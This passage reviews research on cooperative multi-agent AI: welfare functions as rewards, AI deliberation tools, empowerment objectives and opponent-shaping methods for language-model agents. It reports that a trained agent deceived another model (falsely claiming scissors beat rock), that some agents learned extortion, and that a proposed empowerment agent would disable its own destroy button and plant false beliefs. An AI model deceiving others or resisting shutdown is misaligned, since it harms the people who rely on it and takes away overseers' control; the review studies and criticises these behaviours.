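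The rule-based reward of Tennant and colleagues may offer a less demanding defence. It penalises defection only against a partner who has cooperated, so a model trained on it can stop cooperating with a defector without being penalised. Conditional cooperation may also influence others more than generosity does. *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026) reports that when researchers at Michigan State University added AI agents to a public goods game, the agents that moved groups towards cooperation were those designed to reciprocate people's actions.

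## Which measure of group welfare should be rewarded?

Any reward for helping a group needs a number that measures how well the group is doing. Most of the experiments so far have used the sum or average of the members' payoffs. Both are examples of what economists call a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual payoffs into one number.

### Three people and three policies

Suppose an agent must choose between three policies that affect three people. Policy A gives them payoffs of 10, 10 and 1. Policy B gives 7, 7 and 5, and policy C gives 6 to each.

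The sum adds everyone's payoffs, and the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them. The minimum, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, is the payoff of the worst-off person. Gini-weighted welfare is a weighted sum that ranks people from worst off to best off and puts more weight on those at the bottom. With three people, one standard choice of weights is 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The weighted sum then equals the average payoff multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality.

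| Policy | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum | Gini-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 | 5.0 |
| B | 7, 7, 5 | 19 | 245 | 5 | 5.9 |
| C | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 216 | 6 | 6.0 |

Policy A has the highest sum, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. C also has the highest Gini-weighted welfare, by a small margin. With flatter weights of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, B would have the highest.

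The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, the generalised p-means, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use to compare policies. For payoffs x₁ to xₙ, welfare is

((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, this measure is the average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, it ranks them in the same order as the product, and as p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. The altruism-and-fairness formula of Wei and colleagues is a version of this measure with unequal weights. In the example, A is best when p is above about 0.65, C is best when p is below about −3.1, and B is best in between. "Give some priority to the worst off" is therefore too vague an instruction for a designer, since it could mean choosing either B or C.

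### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The sum treats a gain of 1 point as equally good whoever receives it, so it can require extreme sacrifices. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthy person who must donate a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. The product treats equal percentage gains as equally good, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The minimum requires only a judgment about who is worst off. Gini weights require that judgment and also a common unit for gains.

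The result can depend on these assumptions. Suppose we record the third person's payoffs in units a hundred times smaller, so they become 100, 500 and 600. Nothing has changed for anyone, but policy C now has the highest sum and policy A the highest minimum. Policy B still has the highest product, because all three products are a hundred times larger.

The product needs a meaningful zero instead, because adding the same amount to every payoff can change the ranking. If 10 is added to every payoff in the original example, A has the highest product (4,400, against 4,335 for B). A single payoff of zero also makes the product zero, however well everyone else does. Points in a game have a known unit and zero. Survey answers and predicted approval scores have neither, so a designer who uses them in a welfare function has to choose both, which is a moral choice as well as a technical one.

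### Small gains for very many people

The measures also differ in whether small gains to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. Suppose everyone has a payoff of 10, and a new policy cuts one person's payoff to 1 while raising everyone else's to 10.001. The sum goes up if more than 9,000 people gain, Gini-weighted welfare if about 18,000 do, and the product if about 23,000 do. The minimum falls no matter how many people gain. In a city of a million people, the policy would therefore increase three of the four measures, even though one person would lose most of their payoff and nobody else would notice the benefit.

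Gini weights do little to protect a single victim because the worst-off person's weight is never more than twice the average weight. They protect a large disadvantaged class much better.

Rewarding the minimum protects the victim but gives no weight to the other 999,999 people unless one of them becomes the worst off. If nothing can help the worst-off person, every policy that leaves that person's payoff unchanged gets the same score, and training has no basis for choosing among them. Measurement error is also a serious problem, because the lowest of a million noisy measurements is likely to be low partly because of error. Designers can avoid some of these problems by combining rules. For example, they could maximise the sum among policies that leave nobody with a payoff below 5, which selects policy B.

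### From a formula to a training signal

The sum is easy to use in training because an algorithm can add up everyone's rewards at each step. With the other measures, the result can depend on whether the algorithm applies them at each step or to long-run totals. If two people take turns receiving 10 points, the minimum reward is 0 at every step, although both end up with the same total. The algorithm should therefore usually apply these measures to each person's long-run total.

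Chance raises a similar problem. Suppose a policy flips a coin to decide which of two people gets 10 points and which gets nothing. Each person's expected score is 5, so the minimum expected score is also 5, but the minimum score after any flip is 0. Kim and colleagues suggest applying the rule to expected results when a policy will run many times, and to each actual result when a single run matters most.

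Xu and colleagues built the product into the objective of each agent. Maximising a product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms, so agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + α × (the sum of log Vⱼ over all other agents).

Here V is an agent's expected long-run reward, and α, the weight on others, runs from 0 to 1. During training, the algorithm divides each agent's gain from an action by that agent's V. A gain of 1 for an agent with V = 2 therefore counts as much as a gain of 5 for an agent with V = 10.

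In a two-player social dilemma, neither player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation if

α ≥ (log T − log R) ÷ (log R − log S),

where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and S for cooperating alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 doesn't fit this formula, because 0 has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of 0.16, and adding 10 gives 0.28. An ordinary weighted sum needs a weight of 0.33 in both cases. How altruistic these agents must be therefore depends partly on where the designer puts zero.

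Xu and colleagues tested the objective on seven agents in Cleanup. With α = 1, which makes the objective logarithmic, the group reached about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents trained on the plain sum. All seven agents picked similar amounts under the logarithmic objective, whereas only two learned to pick apples under the sum, and the Gini coefficient there was near 0.8.

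The fairness rule produced a higher total than training on the sum did. Agents that had fully optimised the sum would have collected at least as many apples as any others, so the agents trained on it must have got stuck. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the credit assignment problem of team rewards. With their main algorithm, full sharing was also the worst setting they tried, and α = 0.7 was the best. The evidence comes from one game with short episodes and plentiful apples, where equal shares reduced the group's total only slightly. The main algorithm also puts the new objective into a standard method without a proof that the updates still improve the result.

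### Preparing several policies

A designer who can't settle on one rule can train a few policies and let the people responsible compare the results. The algorithm by Kim and colleagues first finds the best policy for a very low p, which is close to the minimum rule. It then raises p until it can no longer guarantee that this policy achieves a chosen share of the best possible welfare, such as 90 per cent. At that point it adds the best policy for the new p, and it repeats the process until p reaches 1.

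In the three-person example, policy B alone achieves at least 83 per cent of the best possible welfare for every p up to 1. B and C together achieve at least 90 per cent. Kim and colleagues proved a limit on how many policies the set needs. This limit depends on the required accuracy and on the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but not on the number of people.

A few policies were enough in their tests. In a simulation of disaster aid for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, one policy guaranteed 71 per cent of the best possible welfare under every rule in the family, two guaranteed 90 per cent, and four guaranteed 99.8 per cent. Four policies picked at random guaranteed only 61 per cent. Another test used data from an Indian maternal health programme in which health workers can phone only some of the enrolled women. Two policies guaranteed 98 per cent in that test.

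The search can take a lot of computation. Finding the four disaster policies meant solving 43 optimisation problems, even though the algorithm made each one relatively easy by choosing among existing policies. Even with a high guarantee, individuals may still care which policy is chosen. For example, B is nearly as good as A when measured by the sum, but the third person gets 5 under one and 1 under the other.

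### One language model and many opinions

A language model may have to serve many people who disagree, and there are no game points to show how well it serves each of them. Developers commonly train a single reward model on ratings from many people, as if they all shared one set of preferences. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, predicted each person's approval separately. Their system worked as follows:

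1. Four or five people in the UK each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and wrote 16 possible group statements.
3. A reward model read one person's opinion and one statement, and predicted how far that person would agree. It did this for every person and every statement.
4. A welfare function from the p-mean family combined the predictions for each statement, and the system showed the group the statement with the highest score.
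5. People rated the statements for agreement and quality. The researchers trained the reward model on the agreement ratings, fine-tuned the writing model on statements rated highly for quality, and repeated the cycle.

The welfare function selected among finished statements and never served as a reward for the model that wrote them, so it is easy to switch to a different welfare function after training.

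In the main tests, the system selected statements by average predicted agreement. When people started out on different sides of a question, it produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent without the selection step. The statements also reflected the opinions of the particular group. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on a 7-point scale, while quality ratings hardly changed.

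Bakker and colleagues then compared the average, the product and the minimum as rules for selecting statements. They expected each rule to produce the best results by its own standard, but none did. The only clear difference was the opposite of what they expected, as statements chosen for the highest average left the most dissatisfied person happier than statements chosen for the highest minimum did.

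They suggest that choosing by the average already helped the most dissatisfied people. The 16 statements may also have been too similar for the rule to matter, since the same model wrote them all from the same opinions. Another plausible reason is prediction error, since the minimum relies on a single prediction and a mistake about one person can decide the choice. A designer who wants a welfare rule to have an effect may therefore need a wider range of options and better predictions before refining the rule.

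### The Habermas Machine

A later version of this system, the Habermas Machine, replaced the welfare score with a simulated election (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). The reward model predicted how each person would rank the candidate statements, and a ranked-choice voting method picked the winner. Participants could then criticise the winning statement, and the system wrote new versions in response.

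In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. After deliberation with the machine, the gap between the larger and smaller sides within a group widened by about 8 percentage points on average, which means people moved towards a common position. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Reading each other's opinions alone had no such effect.

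Minorities made up 29 per cent of participants on average in groups that disagreed. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the versions written after criticism. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence when human mediators wrote the preferred statement, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure than to the machine.

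The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that adding up strengths of preference assumes one person's strength is comparable to another's, and rewards people who exaggerate theirs. Rankings avoid both problems because they leave out strength of preference. But this also means they don't show how badly a decision hurts someone. In the three-person example, two people rank policy A first and one ranks it last, so A wins the vote, just as it wins when their scores are added up.

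The experiments involved groups of about five. For a thousand residents, the essay proposes 100 virtual tables of ten people. The system would merge the tables' statements in clusters of ten, then merge the results again. This keeps each step small enough for people to check, but it could also magnify the influence of well-placed groups. If every stage followed a majority of six in ten, a proposal could win with the support of 216 of the 1,000 residents (6 × 6 × 6). The Habermas Machine looks for common ground instead of just following the majority, but nobody has shown that this would prevent the problem at such a scale.

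### Protecting the worst-served group

Welfare functions can also be part of the training reward. Kim and colleagues cite recent methods that combine several people's reward models using the Nash product, the minimum or a related fairness rule. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) uses the minimum. It groups people with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group's data, and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group currently scores lowest.

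Suppose 90 per cent of users like short answers and 10 per cent need detailed ones. Short answers score 9 with the majority and 1 with the minority, while a mixed style scores 7 and 6. Short answers have the higher average score across all users, 8.2 to 6.9, but the mixed style wins by 6 to 1 under the minimum rule, which counts only the score from the less satisfied group.

Taking the minimum over groups rather than individuals makes the rule less sensitive to one faulty measurement. But the rule protects only groups that the algorithm detects, so a small group that the algorithm merges with a larger one gets no protection. The scores of different groups must still be comparable. Kim and colleagues observe that most of this research also takes the welfare function as given.

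### Rewarding people's power to pursue their own goals

All these methods need an estimate of what people want or how well off they are. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose rewarding an agent for people's power to reach their goals, whatever those goals may be. The agent doesn't try to guess anyone's actual goal. It considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates, for each goal g, the probability V(g) that a person would reach it, allowing for human habits and mistakes. The person's power, measured in bits, is

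power = log₂ X, where X is the sum of V(g)² over all possible goals.

Someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty has X = 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in total, can reach any chosen result with probability 0.5, so X = 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the agent for giving people reliable options.

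The agent's reward for a group falls as the sum of 1 ÷ X over all people rises, where X is a person's effective number of options. This ranks situations in the same order as the p-mean of X with p = −1, so it lies between the product and the minimum. It also protects a person's last choice. If someone with two options loses one, their 1 ÷ X rises from 0.5 to 1. However many options another person with two then gains, their 1 ÷ X falls by less than 0.5, so the trade would lower the agent's reward.

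However, it could justify the trade if enough people gained. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a setting, ξ, to control how strongly the measure protects the least powerful. Taking away a person's last choice is never worthwhile if at most 2^ξ − 1 people gain, each starting with two options. The 2025 version uses ξ = 1, so this guarantee covers only one gainer. Extending it to a million gainers would require ξ to be about 20, and at that level the measure behaves much like the minimum and shares its weaknesses.

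In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. The experiment shows that the objective can produce useful help, but it involved only one person, so it couldn't test how the agent would balance power within a group.

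The 2026 paper derives the measure from a list of desired properties and works out what an agent would do in simple situations. The agent would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. It would also check important orders. If a patient person gives or confirms the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, the agent would ask them to confirm once before acting.

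### Gaming and paternalism

Any fixed measure creates an incentive to raise the number without improving what it stands for. People can exaggerate how strongly they prefer an outcome, for example. Asking them to rank the outcomes instead prevents this, but they can still submit false rankings. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under every non-random voting method with at least three possible winners, a voter can sometimes get a better result by ranking falsely, unless one voter alone decides the result.

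The power measure is harder to exploit through exaggeration because the probability of reaching a goal can't exceed 1, so people get no extra weight for wanting something intensely. But the result depends heavily on which goals the designer counts. A person who can choose from 1,024 ice cream flavours has 10 bits of power, while one who can decide freely whether to marry, emigrate or change jobs has only 3. Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of goals or level of detail could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

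Their main protection against errors in the measure is soft maximisation, which means the agent chooses higher-scoring actions more often but not always. In the 2026 version, with the relevant setting at 5, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 32 times as likely to be chosen. This limits the damage from small errors but helps little against large ones. If the measure overrates a harmful action by 3 bits, that action becomes about 33,000 times as likely as it should be relative to an alternative.

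An agent that lets people choose their own goals could still be paternalistic. Heitzig and Potham predict that their agent would usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help, but would usually leave a pause button working. It might withhold the means of self-harm. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them coordinate.

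They reply that such behaviour would occur only when it increased people's total power, so it may not be undesirable, and that a penalty for creating false beliefs could discourage deception. The penalty is sensible, but the rest of the reply is weak because it relies on the measure it is meant to defend. Someone who presses the destroy button and finds it disabled has lost an important choice, even if the agent calculates that people's total power has increased.

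A better reply is to let people correct the measure or its results. The set of policies from Kim and colleagues leaves the final choice to people, and the Habermas Machine let participants object to a statement before it was revised. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People can also vote directly on rules for sharing gains. These methods aren't neutral, since someone still decides who takes part and which options they see, but they let people notice and fix mistakes that the designer didn't foresee. Developers can also keep some decisions outside the measure, such as whether to shut the agent down, so that no predicted gain in welfare can outweigh them.

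## Can self-interested agents learn to cooperate through reciprocity?

Reciprocity can produce cooperation even among agents that care only about their own rewards, whereas team rewards and social preferences change an agent's goal. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating always gives an agent 1 point less than defecting and gives its partner 3 points more. A tit-for-tat partner copies the agent's previous move, so each cooperative move also earns the agent 3 points one round later, for a net discounted gain of 3γ − 1. This is positive if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. Two agents this patient that play tit-for-tat therefore have no reason to stop cooperating.

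Constant defection is stable too, because an agent that cooperates with a constant defector loses 1 point each time and gets nothing back. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that most games that are at all complex have infinitely many equilibria, some of them very bad. Self-interested agents can cooperate in principle, but they have to learn to reach one of the better equilibria.

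### Why ordinary learners defect

At the start of training, both agents act almost at random, so each faces a partner that cooperates about half the time, whatever happened in the previous round. Defecting against such a partner saves 1 point and doesn't reduce later rewards, so both agents learn to defect. Once both mostly defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

Ordinary learners tend to end up in mutual defection because each agent treats the other as a fixed part of the environment. Each learns whatever earns the most reward against its partner's current policy, without accounting for how its own defection teaches the partner to defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran 50 training runs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Ordinary learners ended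 with an average of −1.98. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Geng and colleagues saw learners escape from mutual defection, but that escape depended on noise in the updates.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

Opponent shaping trains an agent to take account of how its actions change what other learners learn. "Opponent" here means any other player, including a potential partner. The method of Foerster and colleagues, known as LOLA, was among the first. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ stands for the partner's current parameters. A LOLA agent instead raises

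V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. For small steps, the change in θ₁ is approximately

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the slopes with respect to each agent's parameters, and δ and η are the agents' step sizes. The part before the plus sign is ordinary learning. In the part after it, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction of the partner's learning.

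Suppose the partner is learning how often to cooperate, and the agent is learning r, the amount by which its chance of cooperating is higher after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects. Each cooperative move then gains the partner 3γr − 1 points. If r = 0, the partner learns to defect, but if r is large enough, the partner learns to cooperate, and each of its cooperative moves gives the agent 3 points. LOLA's extra term therefore pushes r up. An ordinary learner misses this benefit because it treats the partner's policy as fixed, in which case cooperating in return only loses it 1 point each time.

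Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary learners. Adopting LOLA was also in each agent's own interest. In a separate comparison, an agent facing an ordinary learner earned −1.28 with LOLA and −1.99 without it. When both agents used LOLA, each earned −1.04.

LOLA has serious limits, however. It needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them. Foerster and colleagues tested both cases in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and taking a coin of the partner's colour harms the partner. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the parameters. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA*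 (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt.

A later method, M-FOS, treats each complete game as one step in a longer game and learns from experience how its policy affects the partner's later behaviour, so it doesn't need the partner's parameters. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that self-interested M-FOS agents learned extortion, a strategy that punishes defection and reciprocates cooperation only some of the time.

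For example, suppose an extorter cooperates after half of its partner's cooperative moves and never after a defection. With γ close to 1, each cooperative move gains the partner 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 points, so the partner's best policy is to cooperate every time. The extorter then earns 3.5 points a round and the partner 1.5, which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection but much less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. M-FOS led weaker learners to full mutual cooperation only when its reward was the average of all players' rewards.

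A language model can influence how another one learns, either to exploit it or to improve their joint results. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model to influence another that kept learning between games. The trained model steered the other into exploitable behaviour in competitive games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and improved joint results in cooperative games.

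### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in the training signal. As in MAGRPO, training favours actions with a positive advantage, here meaning those that do better than the agent's average in the same situation. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ × H₁(t) × A₂(t),

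where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. H₁(t) is the sum of agent 1's own past advantages, with older ones discounted:

H₁(t) = γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …

H₁ is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse.

Suppose an agent currently cooperates half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If we ignore later rounds, the advantage of cooperating (the payoff minus the player's average) is −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for its partner. Ordinary training would therefore make the agent less likely to cooperate. Now let β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

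If the agent has recently done well, with H₁ = 2, the new signal for cooperating is −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.2, so training makes cooperation more likely after such a history. If it has recently done badly, with H₁ = −2, the signal is −0.5 − 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = −3.2, and training pushes the agent towards defection more strongly than ordinary learning would.

The rule follows from assuming that the partner chooses actions more often if they bring it more reward in the long run. The agent therefore benefits from rewarding the partner for recent moves that helped the agent, so that the partner repeats them, and from punishing the partner for moves that hurt the agent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat.

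The extra term resembles a social preference whose weight changes sign. Training favours helping the partner after a good history and harming it after a bad one, even at some loss to the agent itself. Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term is zero at any equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the rule doesn't push agents out of it once they reach it, and they have to discover the value of reciprocity earlier in training.

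### Bargaining between language models

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) therefore adapted Advantage Alignment instead. They tested it in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The simplest game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers labelled the actions A and B and left out the game's name, so that a model couldn't simply recall the famous example.

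In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each player values each kind of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both know all the values. Each player requests a quantity of each kind, and if the requests exceed the supply, the players split the supply in proportion to their requests. The pair does best if each item goes to whoever values it more, but either player gains in a single round by asking for everything.

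Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins, and each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, request coins and then see each other's hands. Each player averages 50 points a round if the player with the winning hand always takes all the coins, compared with 27.5 if both always ask for all of them.

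When each agent's reward was its own score, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated some of the time at first, then moved towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

The researchers then used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare greedy agents, unconditional cooperators and agents trained with Advantage Alignment. In Split No-Comm, the greedy agents and cooperators followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, where an agent has to converse, the researchers trained the greedy agents on their own scores and the cooperators on the sum of both players' scores. The table shows average points per round, with the first-named agent's score first.

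| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

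In Trust-and-Split, two agents trained on the sum of their rewards got nearly perfect results together, but one such agent had no defence against a greedy opponent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less together, but did almost as well against greedy opponents as greedy agents did against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with opponents that always cooperated, and against one that always defected they lost only the first round.

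The table also suggests that Advantage Alignment agents exploit cooperators. Failed training runs may explain part of this, since two of the eight runs in each bargaining game ended in greedy play. If those two took as much from cooperators as ordinary greedy agents did, the other six averaged about 43 points in Trust-and-Split, and so did their partners. Under the same assumption, the other six averaged about 131 in Split No-Comm, while their partners averaged about 114. The successful agents therefore seem to have exploited cooperators only in Split No-Comm.

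A harder test is an opponent that learns to beat a particular agent. Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, and trained a Qwen agent against it in Trust-and-Split to maximize its own score. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this. When the researchers trained new agents in the same way against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher.

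Telling a model to reciprocate was less effective. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same approach didn't produce robust cooperation in the two bargaining games, where an agent has to judge what counts as a fair request before it can reciprocate.

Training with Advantage Alignment requires knowing the other player's advantages, and therefore its rewards. This is easy in self-play, where the developer runs both sides, but a company could not apply the rule directly to a rival's agent whose rewards it can't see. Once trained, the agent needs only what it observes in the game, not the other player's rewards or private information, so it can play with unfamiliar players.

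The method is still fragile. Besides the failed Qwen runs, all three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3, in Trust-and-Split with the same settings broke down after about 400 steps, and the model produced malformed text.

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Shaping a partner's learning often leads to fair cooperation, which is surprising because extorting the partner is often the most profitable strategy. Meulemans and colleagues offer an explanation based on agents that watch others learn. Each learning-aware agent plays a long series of games with a partner that updates its policy between games. The agent updates its own policy only at the end of the series, and training credits each action with rewards from later games as well as the current one. The agent can then learn by trial and error, for example, that punishing defection early makes the partner more cooperative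 later. It doesn't need to know the partner's parameters or how the partner learns.

A partner usually learns from a batch of games at once, so a single action has a tiny effect on what the partner learns. The method adds up these effects across the batch. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with M-FOS, which gives too much weight to the current game, the whole group ended up defecting.

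Against ordinary learners, learning-aware agents became extorters, even when they began by always defecting. But when two extorters trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. The extorter in the earlier example reciprocates half of its partner's cooperative moves, which makes each move worth 0.5 points to the partner. So if both agents are extorters, each can earn more by cooperating more often. As each reciprocates more of the other's cooperation, the reward for cooperating grows for both.

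Groups with only learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection. The agents all updated at the same slow pace, so none could observe how its actions changed what the others learned. Groups that also included ordinary learners did cooperate. Playing against ordinary learners taught the learning-aware agents to extort instead of always defecting, and playing against each other made them extort less.

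The same account explains why LOLA works only with a short look-ahead. If a LOLA agent simulates a few of its partner's learning steps, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is itself a shaper. If it simulates 20, the simulated partner becomes easier to exploit, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that this process doesn't require learning-aware training. Their agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Half the time they faced another learning agent, and half the time a random fixed strategy, defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both a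 standard algorithm that rewarded each for its own results and a new one.

Weis and colleagues tested each step of their explanation separately:

1. An agent trained against many fixed strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it.
2. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. An agent that adapts within a game can be shaped within that game, much as an ordinary learner can be shaped between games.
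3. When they trained two such extorters against each other, both became cooperative.

In the full experiment, every learning agent adapts quickly within each game, which makes it open to extortion, while training slowly teaches it to extort others. Agents ended up defecting if the researchers told them who their partner was or removed the fixed strategies. Knowing their partner meant they no longer had to work out its strategy from its behaviour, and removing the fixed strategies left them without a variety of partners to adapt to. The effect of removing the fixed strategies is harder to isolate for the new algorithm, because the researchers also removed its initial training on games between fixed strategies.

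This is encouraging for language models, which already adapt to what they read and have learned from a wide variety of text. But the experiments by Piche and colleagues suggest that modest variety isn't enough. Without the Advantage Alignment term, their language models became greedy even when they also trained against saved earlier versions of themselves. Earlier versions of one model probably differ much less than random strategies. A direct test would be to train language models against a wide range of fixed strategies and reward them only for their own scores.

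### One free-rider in a large pool

Nearly all this evidence comes from pairs of agents. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) covers only two players because each then knows who defected and can punish that player specifically. The same reason applies to reciprocity-based approaches in general.

In a public goods game, an agent can't withhold its contribution from one member alone. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each withheld unit lowers a free-rider's payoff by 0.4, but it also lowers the payoffs of the other two contributors by 0.4 each. Free-riding gains 0.6, so at least two others must withhold a unit for one round to make it unprofitable. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier, free-riding gains 0.984 and each withheld unit lowers the free-rider's payoff by only 0.016, so 62 others would have to withhold. Punishing one agent for keeping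 one unit would then reduce the group's total payoff by about 37 points.

If the threat always worked, agents would never have to carry it out, but they make mistakes. If each agent accidentally fails to contribute 1 per cent of the time, at least one agent fails in about 2 per cent of rounds in a pair and 63 per cent of rounds in a group of 100. A large group that punishes every failure would therefore hardly ever cooperate, but tolerating some failures lets each member free-ride some of the time without being punished.

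People face the same problem. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* attributes the decline of cooperation in repeated games with three or more people partly to the fact that reciprocal acts also harm those who contributed. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* found, in a mathematical model of evolving strategies, that reciprocity does better when groups are small and players remember more. Longer memory may not help language models, though, because a longer visible history made most post-trained models less cooperative.

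Advantage Alignment has a version for many players, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also uses. It replaces the partner's advantage with the sum of everyone else's:

Aᵢ(t) + βγ × Hᵢ(t) × (the sum of Aⱼ(t) over all other agents).

Hᵢ records how well agent i has done but not who was responsible. When agent i has done badly, the rule therefore favours actions that harm the others as a whole, including those who cooperated. The agent could still learn to single out whoever was responsible if the environment allowed it.

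Duque and colleagues tried this version on seven agents in Commons Harvest. They tested five copies of the trained agent alongside two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a strong exploiter scores 1, the best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. This is the strongest result for more than two players, although it comes from the best of ten training runs.

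However, instead of withdrawing cooperation from the group, each winning agent guarded a patch of apples, fired at agents that approached, and harvested its patch with moderate restraint. Guarding makes a shared resource more like private property, and firing hits only the intruder. Agents with a higher β instead moved around the patches and left some apples on each. That policy was better for the group when everyone followed it, but greedy agents could exploit it.

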